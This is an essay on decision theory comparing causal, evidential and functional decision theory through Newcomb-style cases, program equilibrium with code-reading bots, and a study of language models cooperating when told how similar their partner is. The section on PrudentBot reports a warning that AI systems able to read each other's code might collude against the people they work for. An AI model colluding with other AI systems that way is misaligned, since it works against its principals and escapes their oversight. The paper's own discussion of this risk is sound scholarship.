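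An experiment on acts starts when the agent is about to choose. The experimenter holds fixed everything that the choice doesn't cause, including the contents of box B, and finds that taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. An experiment on theories starts earlier, before the agent adopts a theory and the predictor makes her forecast. The contents of box B may therefore differ between people with different theories, and those whose theory recommends one box end up much richer on average.

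Supporters of EDT can run a further experiment. They compare acts, as a CDT follower would, but let the prediction vary with the act, which measures a correlation instead of an effect. The three experiments favour these choices:

| What the experiment compares | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, by their effects | both boxes | both boxes | smoke |
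| Acts, by the average return of people who choose them | one box | both boxes | abstain, on the standard reading |
| Theories, by their effects | one box | one box | smoke |

In the smoking lesion problem, testing the effects of acts gives the same result as testing the effects of theories. Suppose smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Half the population has the lesion, and cancer develops in 99% of people with it and 1% of people without it. If an experimenter assigns people at random to smoke or abstain, half of each group will get cancer, so abstainers will average $500,000 and smokers $501,000. Assigning people to theories gives the same figures, because whether someone has the lesion doesn't depend on their theory either. If it did depend on their theory, Greene says, this would be an ordinary Newcomb problem.

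The economist Thomas Schelling set a precedent for judging a rule by its results, whatever principles it rests on. He asked pairs of people to name heads or tails without communicating, with a prize for both if they matched. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. Most people say heads and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

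Greene favours testing theories mainly because it seems odd to count rationality as a handicap. If we equalise people's goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, whoever still does best is presumably the most rational. A two-boxer can accept this and still say that the contents of box B are a matter of luck. The argument works only if we have already decided that the prediction is part of what we are testing.

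A better argument for testing theories is that experiments on acts don't work for some problems. In Death in Damascus, Death tells an agent that he will come for her tomorrow, and he has already written down the city where he predicts she will be. She can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. To compare the two acts, an experimenter has to know how likely Death is to be in each city. But as soon as the agent leans towards staying, she expects Death in Damascus and Aleppo looks safer, and the reverse happens when she leans towards fleeing. Because her beliefs change with her leaning, no single situation matches them. An experimenter can easily test theories, though, by comparing how the people who follow each one fare. Nearly everyone dies, but those whose theory tells them to stay save $1,000. If people are also offered a truly random coin for $1, half of those whose theory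 tells them to buy it and obey it will survive.

Even if we decide to test theories, we still have to work out which one wins. Edward McClennen proposed that people should stick to their plans. His followers take one box only if they hear about the predictor in time to make a plan, and in the usual story they don't. Meacham's followers do what they would have bound themselves to do before they had any evidence. Greene reads this proposal causally, since otherwise it would tell people to give up smoking in the lesion case. But then someone with no evidence has to estimate the probability that the predictor hasn't made her forecast yet. If it is below about 0.001, binding oneself to take one box isn't worth the $1,000 it costs. Greene doubts that anyone could specify such a probability, and suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty because it doesn't depend on when things happen.

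### A blackmail letter

Testing acts and testing theories give sharply different results in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program also sends the victim a letter. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

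Suppose she always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. Payers always get the letter and lose $1,000. Refusers get it with probability e and then lose $1,000,000, so their average loss is e × $1,000,000. Refusing is the cheaper policy if

e × $1,000,000 < $1,000, which means e < 0.1%.

The FDT follower refuses at an error rate of 0.09%, where refusers lose $900 on average, and pays at 0.11%, where they lose $1,100. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusers would then lose only $110.) If the blackmailer also overlooks payers with the same probability e, payers' average loss falls to (1 − e) × $1,000, but the threshold for paying falls only from 0.1% to about 0.0999%.

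The totals for 10,000 people of each kind, at an error rate of 0.09%, show what the average conceals:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| People who get a letter | 10,000 | 9 |
| Loss for each of them | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total loss | $10,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Average loss across all 10,000 | $1,000 | $900 |

The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine who get a letter would be $999,000 better off if she paid. The FDT follower refuses even after she gets the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Followers of CDT and EDT pay the blackmailer, although either would have paid beforehand for a way to commit herself to refusing.

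### The engineer and the chooser

The disagreement must be about which figures in the table measure good decision-making, since nobody disputes the figures themselves. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), compares people who face the same choice. Among people who have received the letter, CDT followers do far better than FDT followers. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, CDT followers do $1,000 better among people who see a full box B, and also among people who see an empty one. FDT followers do better only if we also count how often each kind of person ends up in each situation. Schwarz thinks those frequencies are irrelevant to someone who already has the letter: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

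In Schwarz's own example, the blackmailer demands only $1 and threatens ruin. A commenter objects that FDT would often tell the victim to pay such a small sum. The commenter is right, because an FDT follower refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is lower than the demand divided by the harm. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, that means less than one error in a million cases. Schwarz replies that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and that refusing would then be insane.

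Schwarz accepts that counting the situations people end up in makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole life. But the agent faces a different question, because she has to choose in the situation she is actually in. Schwarz also doubts that the engineer should build an FDT follower. The engineer could instead build a CDT follower with different preferences. One who would rather be ruined than submit has no reason to pay a blackmailer, and one who cares about other people will often cooperate with them. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

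But changing an agent's preferences is a strange way to defend her theory of choice. A decision theory is supposed to help people pursue the ends they have, and a victim who wants only to keep her money isn't helped by hearing that a prouder woman would refuse. A commenter similarly complains that this approach abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. He would write each thought experiment as a computer program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and accept the theory whose strategies always score highest. Schwarz replies that someone still has to decide what counts as a high score.

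In Schwarz's case Procreation, FDT seems to do badly even over a lifetime. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. A CDT follower in his position takes his own birth as settled, stays childless and has a much better life.

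One objection is that the father would have needed a similar reason to have children, as would the grandfather, and so on without end. Schwarz replies that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father's choice was the same. Another commenter says the comparison is unequal, because an FDT follower who stayed childless would never have existed, while a CDT follower loses nothing by staying childless. The case does give FDT a special role, since the father follows FDT whatever theory the son follows.

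We could remove that role by giving each man a father who shares his theory. Few CDT followers would then be born, but those who were would have better lives than the FDT followers. The result again depends on the measure, since an average over people who exist would favour CDT, while one that also counted the people who were never born could favour FDT.

In a later comment, Schwarz says he prefers a test that gives each theory's followers a wide range of decision problems, ignores how they came to face them, and compares how well they do. He thinks selfish CDT followers would usually win, but admits he can't prove to FDT's supporters that his test is better than theirs.

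### A bomb in plain view

William MacAskill presents a harder case for FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulated woman took Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and FDT recommends that she take Left.

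The reasoning is the same as in the blackmail case. People who would take Right always pay $100, and people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. If we put a dollar value on her life, taking Left is the better policy unless that value is above $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks this case refutes FDT because FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain of her situation and of what each option will give her should take the option that gives her the most.

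His description doesn't say what the simulated woman saw. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment Theory* (2026) specifies that the predictor forecasts what the woman would do if she saw a bomb in Left. Under FDT, she should still take Left.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that almost everyone who would take Left keeps their life and their $100. It quotes a comparison with plane crashes: nobody calls the passengers foolish for boarding, since flying was a good bet. But the passengers didn't know about the crash when they boarded, whereas the woman can see the bomb when she chooses. The comparison supports taking Left only if we already accept that she should act on the policy she would have chosen in advance.

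Abram Demski's reply to MacAskill defends that view more directly. Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also say how people come to face it, and that we should judge people by how well they do across that whole process. The predictor in the Bomb case has a tiny error rate, so the problem also includes the enormous number of cases in which Left is safe. Demski's standard is expected utility under the prior, the probabilities that hold before anyone observes anything. By that standard, UDT does best in any problem that can be written as a single-player game with known probabilities.

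MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. Under her prior, avocado was the better choice, but she should obviously now choose hummus. Demski answers that the standard applies to policies, and the best policy under her prior was to eat whichever she turned out to like. This resolves the sandwich case but not the bomb case, where the best policy and the best act differ.

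### Criteria and procedures

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have confused criteria for judging acts with procedures for choosing them. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose. She also needs a procedure, such as developing her pieces early and keeping her queen back. MacAskill understands CDT and EDT as criteria. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly praise FDT for what its followers earn over time, which is a reason to recommend it as a procedure. If MacAskill is right, FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT.

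He adds that the best procedure depends on the world. For example, nobody should want their daughter to follow FDT in a country that burns FDT followers at the stake. In an ordinary country, the best procedure would be a collection of rough rules, since no brain can constantly compute what any of these theories recommends.

The 2021 defence answers that FDT only has to do well in fair circumstances, which exclude the stake, and that people can approximate a theory they can't compute. The second answer seems right, and CDT's supporters need it too. The first depends on a definition of fairness, and the defence concedes that an exact one is still needed.

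MacAskill calls the appeal to fair problems weak until someone defines them and explains why they matter. He also thinks it begs the question to say that FDT does best on the classic cases, because each theory's supporters calculate expected utility in their own way. Schwarz had already raised this objection to the condition that outcomes must depend only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Supporters of CDT and EDT interpret "depend" differently, just as they disagree about what a choice makes a difference to. Schwarz concludes that only an interpretation tailored to FDT favours it.

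The reply in defence is that being a one-boxer gives the most expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and that a decision theory is meant to achieve this, especially if the aim is to build AI systems. This is a good answer to an engineer, but MacAskill would agree about the expected utility and still deny that it makes one-boxing the right act.

MacAskill suggests that CDT's supporters could judge acts and characters separately, each by its effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though it is best to be someone who cooperates, provided that other people can recognize this trait and respond to it. This view explains much of FDT's appeal without implying that anyone should pick up a bomb. MacAskill accepts that, on this view, the right kind of person will knowingly do the wrong thing.

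Anyone who tests procedures also has to know what else changes when a procedure gives a different answer. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and only then. It calculates the negative of each sum if people there read the minus sign as we do, but does the same thing as ours if they use the sign to mark positive numbers. He concludes that whether two machines run the same procedure depends on how we interpret them, and that the same is true of a woman and a predictor's simulation of her.

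The defence replies that both calculators rely on the same underlying addition, however anyone reads the display. That is plausible for calculators but doesn't provide a general rule. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be correct once we assume that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill objects to that assumption, which looks doubtful if the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. The defence accepts that FDT recommends two-boxing against such a predictor.

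### Is there a neutral score?

Two-boxers have often relied on dominance, which doesn't seem to depend on any measure of long-run success. One act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held constant, it is sometimes better and never worse. Taking both boxes dominates taking only box B because it yields $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that whether one act dominates another depends on what "the rest of the world" includes. CDT's supporters hold constant whatever the act doesn't cause, while FDT's supporters hold constant the link between the procedure and the prediction. If that link is held constant, the contents of box B change with the choice, and two-boxing no longer dominates. One could even say that an act dominates whenever the people who choose it get a higher average return, in which case abstaining dominates smoking in the lesion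 case. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between them.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer to compare theories by how much utility they achieve, but the same difficulty arises there. In *The Lack of Performance Metrics for CDT Versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that even on a single problem, there is no agreed way to measure which theory does better. To score a choice, we have to say what would have happened otherwise, and the theories disagree about that. Oesterheld suspects that settling on a measure is about as hard as settling on a theory, since it is fairly easy to get from a plausible measure to the theory it favours and back.

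The blackmail case fits this description. We get CDT's answer if we score the victim by what paying would cause, and FDT's if we score her by the average loss of everyone with her policy.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that calling one decision theory "better" than another could mean. If a miracle overrode an agent's nature at the moment of choice, for example, the predictor could not have foreseen it, and taking both boxes would pay more. If we instead ask which actual people's choices correlate with the best outcomes, EDT wins almost by definition. We could also ask what happens to people who consciously adopt a theory, or to machines whose programmers believe in it. These two answers would differ if a demon punished those who believe in the theory but ignored everyone else. The post concludes that once we specify exactly what we want from a decision theory, there is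 nothing left to debate about which one is best.

That claim is too strong. Even with an exact measure, finding out which theory does best can take a proof or a long calculation. People can also have good reasons to prefer one measure for a particular purpose. A commenter compares decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry, when several rough classifications each had their uses and nobody could have guessed how much better the periodic table would be. A future theory might make one measure seem as natural as the periodic table, but none has done so yet.

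### What payoffs can still establish

People who disagree about rationality can still agree about payoffs. Once they have specified whom they are comparing, when the comparison starts and what stays the same, the result is a fact that supporters of every theory should accept. For example, a CDT follower can accept that refusers lose less on average when the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%, and an FDT follower can accept that a victim who has received a letter loses less by paying.

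The one-boxers' winnings also matter to people who think one-boxing is a mistake. Like Reena, any CDT follower who expects to meet the predictor has reason to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor studies her. If the predictor is 99% accurate, committing raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so by her own theory she should pay up to $979,000 for a way to commit. But the payoffs don't settle what someone already standing in front of the boxes should do.

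Some results are the same whichever measure we use. Smoking does better than abstaining in the lesion case whether we test the effects of acts or of theories, so anyone who recommends abstaining has to defend judging acts by correlation alone. When no one predicts anything and acts are correlated only with what they cause, all three of Greene's experiments give the same result, so the choice of experiment can't explain why a theory loses there.

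Comparing procedures is also what an engineer needs, provided she knows what her agent will face. An agent that may meet the blackmailer should refuse if the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09% and pay if it is 0.11%. If she is unsure of the rate, she can use her average estimate, because a refuser's expected loss rises in proportion to the rate. For example, if she thinks the rate has a 90% chance of being 0.05% and a 10% chance of being 1%, her average estimate is 0.145%. She should therefore build an agent that pays, even though the blackmailer is probably accurate enough to make refusing the better policy.

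## What changes when agents can read each other's procedures?

In the original version of Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit himself is stranded in the desert and promises a driver a large reward if she takes him home. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home will be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver has no brain scanner, but a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. She can tell that he is lying, and she leaves him there.

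Parfit argues that he can't avoid this by deciding now to pay, because nobody can decide to do something he knows he won't do. If Parfit can sincerely decide to pay, he isn't someone who never acts against his own interests. He would be better off if he were trustworthy and kept his promises even when doing so was worse for him.

The driver doesn't have to be very good at reading faces. Suppose the fare is $1,000 and the traveller values his rescue at $1,000,000. Being the kind of person who would pay loses him at most $1,000, so it is worthwhile if it raises his chance of rescue by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

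### Constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on cases like this, most fully in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who always does what will serve her best, with a constrained maximiser. The constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements even when breaking them would serve her better, as long as the other people are disposed to do the same. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it brings the highest utility anyone can practically get from dealing with others. Second, it is rational to act on that disposition once someone has it.

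The first step depends on how readable people are. Parfit pointed out that it would be better still to look trustworthy and cheat in secret. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, meaning they can't reliably hide their intentions.

How translucent agents have to be depends on the payoffs. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose everyone else is a constrained maximiser who always recognises other constrained maximisers and detects a cheat with probability d. A cheat gets 1 when detected and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2d. A constrained maximiser gets 2, so she does better if d is above 0.5. If the others also fail to recognise one constrained maximiser in ten, and both players defect in those cases, her average falls to 1.9 and the threshold rises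 to 0.55.

The main objection is to the second step. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that a disposition can be useful to have, but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide anything from the other. One has a bomb and hopes to make the other his slave by threatening to set it off. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. In a lapse, the bomber still threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acts are rational whenever they come from a useful disposition, it is rational for the threat-ignorer to keep the coconut, even though he will die as a result.

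Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later required that the person still have reason to believe acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had saved the man's life earlier and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Under Gauthier's revised principle, the man should still keep the coconut, because the disposition has brought him more good than harm overall.

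Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must be useful at the moment of acting. The man may then hand over the coconut, but the traveller may also keep his money once the driver has brought him home. Being trustworthy helped him negotiate the lift, but now it only costs him $1,000. A principle that lets people abandon a disposition as soon as it becomes a burden can't support the promise-keeping that Gauthier set out to defend.

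A second example, based on Thomas Schelling's work, separates dispositions from acts more sharply. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber gives up. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational too. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and calls the case "rational irrationality".

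Gauthier also argued that, under the ordinary self-interest theory, people should adopt his theory of rationality instead, since believing it would be better for them. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with a reply. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, the fact that it supports adopting Gauthier's theory is no evidence that Gauthier's theory is true. This reply limits what FDT's supporters can conclude from Reena, the CDT follower who resolves to choose as Gloria would. Her resolution is rational under CDT, but that can't show that CDT is wrong about the choices themselves.

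Gauthier's best answer concerns threats of nuclear retaliation. He held that if a policy is rational, the acts it requires can't be irrational. Parfit replies that deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate, and that the act is an unwelcome side effect. But for someone whom others can read perfectly, the distinction makes no practical difference, because he can't have the intention unless he would act on it. Parfit and Gauthier would both advise the traveller, before the driver stops, to become trustworthy if he can. They disagree only about whether he is rational when he pays, much as FDT's supporters and critics disagree about the victim of mechanical blackmail who has already received the letter.

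### Programs that read programs

A computer program can be far more readable than a blushing traveller. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies games in which each player hands in a program to play on her behalf. A program is both a set of instructions and a file, so each program can read the other before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players might hand in this one:

*If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

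The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If a player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the other program defects, and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing her program while the other keeps hers. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Players who couldn't read each other's programs would not have this reason to cooperate.

The same device supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the others did their worst. In this game, that minimum is 1. For example, both players could submit a program under which the first always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time, and which defects if the other player's program has different text. They would average 1.2 and 2.4. Being able to read each other's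 programs makes an agreement possible but doesn't determine who gains more from it.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the exact-match program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with copies of itself. An extra space in the text is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, likewise considers the arrangement fragile. A game against CliqueBot is not algorithm-invariant, because the opponent's payoff depends on its code as well as its actions. CliqueBot can cooperate with one opponent and defect against another that acts identically in every game.

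Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot to respond to its opponent's behaviour. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof about the other, which is doing the same. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code. In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev first showed that the two FairBots cooperate.

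The programs look for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We can encode a proof as a number, so Peano arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs, such as "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of P, then P", it also proves P.

The theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which states "if there is a proof of L, then P". Suppose there is a proof of L. Then there is also a proof that L has a proof, since anyone can check the original. Combining those two proofs gives a proof of P, and we have assumed that P is true if it has a proof. So if there is a proof of L, then P. That is what L states, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, P follows. Peano arithmetic can carry out every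 step of this reasoning.

Let P be "FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 both cooperate". The rest of the argument has five steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates and a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates.
2. FairBot 1 finds the proof about FairBot 2 and cooperates. FairBot 2 finds the proof about FairBot 1 and cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. This follows from the two programs' code, and Peano arithmetic can prove it.
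4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
5. A proof of P therefore exists, each FairBot finds the half it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. It leads to cooperation rather than defection only because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. By the same reasoning, a program that defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, would defect against its own copy.

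FairBot as described may have to search forever, which no real program can do. A bounded FairBot checks only proofs of up to k symbols, and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. It implies that two such programs cooperate once k is large enough, although one might expect them to find no proof and defect however large k is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the required size of k as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs of what many pairs of bounded programs do when they play each other, and marks the remaining pairs as open.

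### Rewarding code and rewarding behaviour

The table gives the payoff of the program on the left against four opponents. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, is a stricter variant of FairBot.

| | An exact copy | A FairBot in another language | A program that always cooperates | A program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
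| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

CliqueBot and FairBot do as well as each other when they play against copies of themselves or against defectors. Their results differ when they meet a willing partner with unfamiliar code, because CliqueBot then loses the gains from cooperation.

FairBot comes close to rewarding behaviour alone. Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of its type treat two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic can prove that those opponents act alike against everyone. But two opponents could act alike without any proof that they do. A FairBot with a limit on its search would also defect against an opponent whose cooperation takes too long to prove, however reliably that opponent cooperates. Arbital gives a similar example of an agent that is too complicated for others to analyse.

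A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent's code and copying the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each needs a small chance, say 5%, of cooperating without running the simulation. A chain of simulations then lasts about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the simulator still cooperates 5% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.95 instead of 1. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs of this kind respond identically to any two opponents that behave the same. A game against one of them is therefore algorithm-invariant, unlike a game against FairBot.

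PrudentBot departs from the ideal differently. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This lets it exploit unconditional cooperators, which Barasz and colleagues consider obviously right. They give the example of a cold virus, which cooperates unconditionally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the person it infects by not mutating into something worse. The person could cooperate in return by going out and spreading the cold, but nobody feels they owe the virus anything.

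FairBot and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate with PrudentBot, but only FairBot gets cooperation in return. PrudentBot treats them differently because of what they would do in another game, so a game against it is fair under Arbital's wider wording but unfair under Yudkowsky and Soares's narrower definition. Barasz and colleagues show that no program of FairBot's type can cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator if it considers only how its opponent treats it.

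"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" doesn't claim that PrudentBot is the best possible program, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Levine warns that AI systems able to read each other's code might use it to collude against the people they work for. Two programs that cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma are by definition better off than if both had defected, but others affected by the game may not be.

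### Intentions that leak

Between sealed minds and published code, there are people whose plans sometimes get out. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two large firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p:

| | Firm 2 holds off | Firm 2 sues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 holds off | 0, 0 | −p, r |
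| Firm 1 sues | r, −p | r − p, r − p |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since suing adds r whatever the other firm does. But each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and there is a probability ε that a decision to sue will leak. Suppose Firm 1 believes that Firm 2 will hold off unless it hears of such a decision, in which case it will sue too. If Firm 1 holds off, it gets 0. If it sues, it gets r for certain and loses p with probability ε, which averages r − εp. Holding off is therefore better when

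εp > r, which means ε > r/p.

If suing brings $1 million and being sued costs $20 million, a leak probability above 5% is enough to deter both sides from suing. Halpern and Pass say that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

The calculation assumes that Firm 2 is certain to hold off if nothing leaks. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, allow for an opponent who might not cooperate. If Firm 2 would hold off only with probability β, a leak provokes a lawsuit only when Firm 2 would have held off, and the condition becomes εβp > r. With β at 50%, the leak probability has to exceed 10%.

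People often cooperate with strangers in anonymous experiments, where their intentions can't leak. Capraro and Halpern suggest that this is because people are used to others seeing through them and bring that expectation into the laboratory. Other researchers have found that liars overestimate how easily people can detect their lies. Capraro and Halpern's model also correctly predicts that people cooperate more when cooperating benefits the other player more, and less when it costs them more. This supports the model only indirectly, since many theories of cooperation predict the same thing.

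A follower of CDT can also hold off on suing for these reasons, because the decision comes before the lawsuit and the leak causes the other firm's response. If Firm 2 instead forecast the decision from information it already had, as Newcomb's predictor does, a CDT follower in charge of Firm 1 would sue. Two firms with the same record of lawsuits could therefore have different reasons for it, depending on when each one's rival learned of its plans.

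### The rock that demands $9

Agents that can read each other's procedures also have to divide things. Suppose two players can share $10 if the first demands an amount and the second accepts what is left. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In online arguments about functional decision theory (FDT), the first player is sometimes a rock with "$9" written on it, meaning an agent that demands $9 whatever anyone else does.

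An FDT follower accepts $1 from the rock, leaving it $9, because refusing wouldn't change its demand. She responds differently to a reasoner who demands $9 because he expects her to give in. For example, she could accept only 55% of the time, so demanding $9 would earn him $4.95 on average. That is less than the $5 he would get from an even split, so he asks for $5 if he can read her procedure.

Critics conclude that a rock can outperform an FDT follower at ordinary bargaining. FDT's supporters reply that the game isn't fair, because the payoff depends on how a player came to demand $9 as well as on the demand itself. The critics find this too convenient. FDT followers will often have to bargain with each other if FDT becomes popular, so it is odd to prove that FDT is best on a class of fair problems that excludes such encounters. The supporters point out that two rocks get nothing from each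 other, while two FDT followers get $5 each. They add that an engineer couldn't collect $9 by building a rock, because an FDT follower would treat the rock's demand as the engineer's and respond as if the engineer had reasoned her way to it as a player.

Both sides are partly right, because the game comes in two versions. The rock would demand $9 even from someone sure to refuse, and the reasoner wouldn't, so the two don't behave alike in general. A partner who treats them differently for that reason is responding to their behaviour in other situations, as PrudentBot does. Whether this is fair depends again on whether we prefer the wider or the narrower definition.

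The engineer's rock behaves exactly like a natural rock in every situation and differs only in its history, so no definition based on behaviour makes it fair to treat the two differently. Treating them differently is still sensible strategy. An employer might give way to a law that fixes wages but hold out against a union that had rewritten its own rules so that it could claim to be unable to compromise. A robber who followed FDT might even keep threatening the man who took the drug, to discourage others from taking it.

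So the game can be both an unfair test and ordinary bargaining. Because the test is unfair, the rock's $9 is no evidence that demanding $9 is wise, since most people who try it won't be treated the way a rock is. But an FDT follower still has to deal with partners who respond this way, which is why Dai refused to set such problems aside.

### Telling language models how alike they are

Copies of a language model have more in common than any two human players, but they can't search for proofs about each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a much cruder kind of information. They told each model how similar it was to its partner in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each model made ten decisions at each score. The scores in this first experiment weren't based on any measurement.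 The researchers also ran the game without mentioning similarity, and again with a note that the score was unavailable.

When nobody mentioned similarity, eight of the models defected essentially every time. The exception was the oldest, GPT-4o, which mixed its choices at every score. The other models responded to the scores in three ways:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
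- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven decisions out of ten, and its rate then fell back to zero.

Ten decisions are too few to show small differences, but a change from never cooperating to always cooperating isn't chance.

To find out why the models cooperated, Kundu and colleagues had another model check the models' chains of thought for 17 possible justifications. All the models gave weight to their own payoffs, and few mentioned the players' joint welfare. As the score rose, more of them reasoned that similar players would choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. Some treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and calculated expected payoffs as an EDT follower would. Like a CDT follower, GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence.

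Kundu and colleagues also worked out when cooperation is stable for players who reason from similarity. Let b be the probability that the partner switches whenever the player does. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defecting expects a payoff of 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2b on average. Continuing to cooperate gives her 2, so she does that if b is above 1/2. Most of the models always cooperated only when similarity was somewhat higher than that. A CDT follower would reject the calculation at any value of b, so we can't use the models' payoffs to judge which of them decides best unless we have already taken a side on Newcomb's problem.

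In another experiment, the researchers told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires, difficult exam questions, and sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. Agreement on coin tosses doesn't predict how a partner will play, but only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise. Even so, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about a quarter of the time and Gemma about two-thirds. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. These models were cooperating based on a reported score, whereas CliqueBot compares its opponent's actual code with its own.

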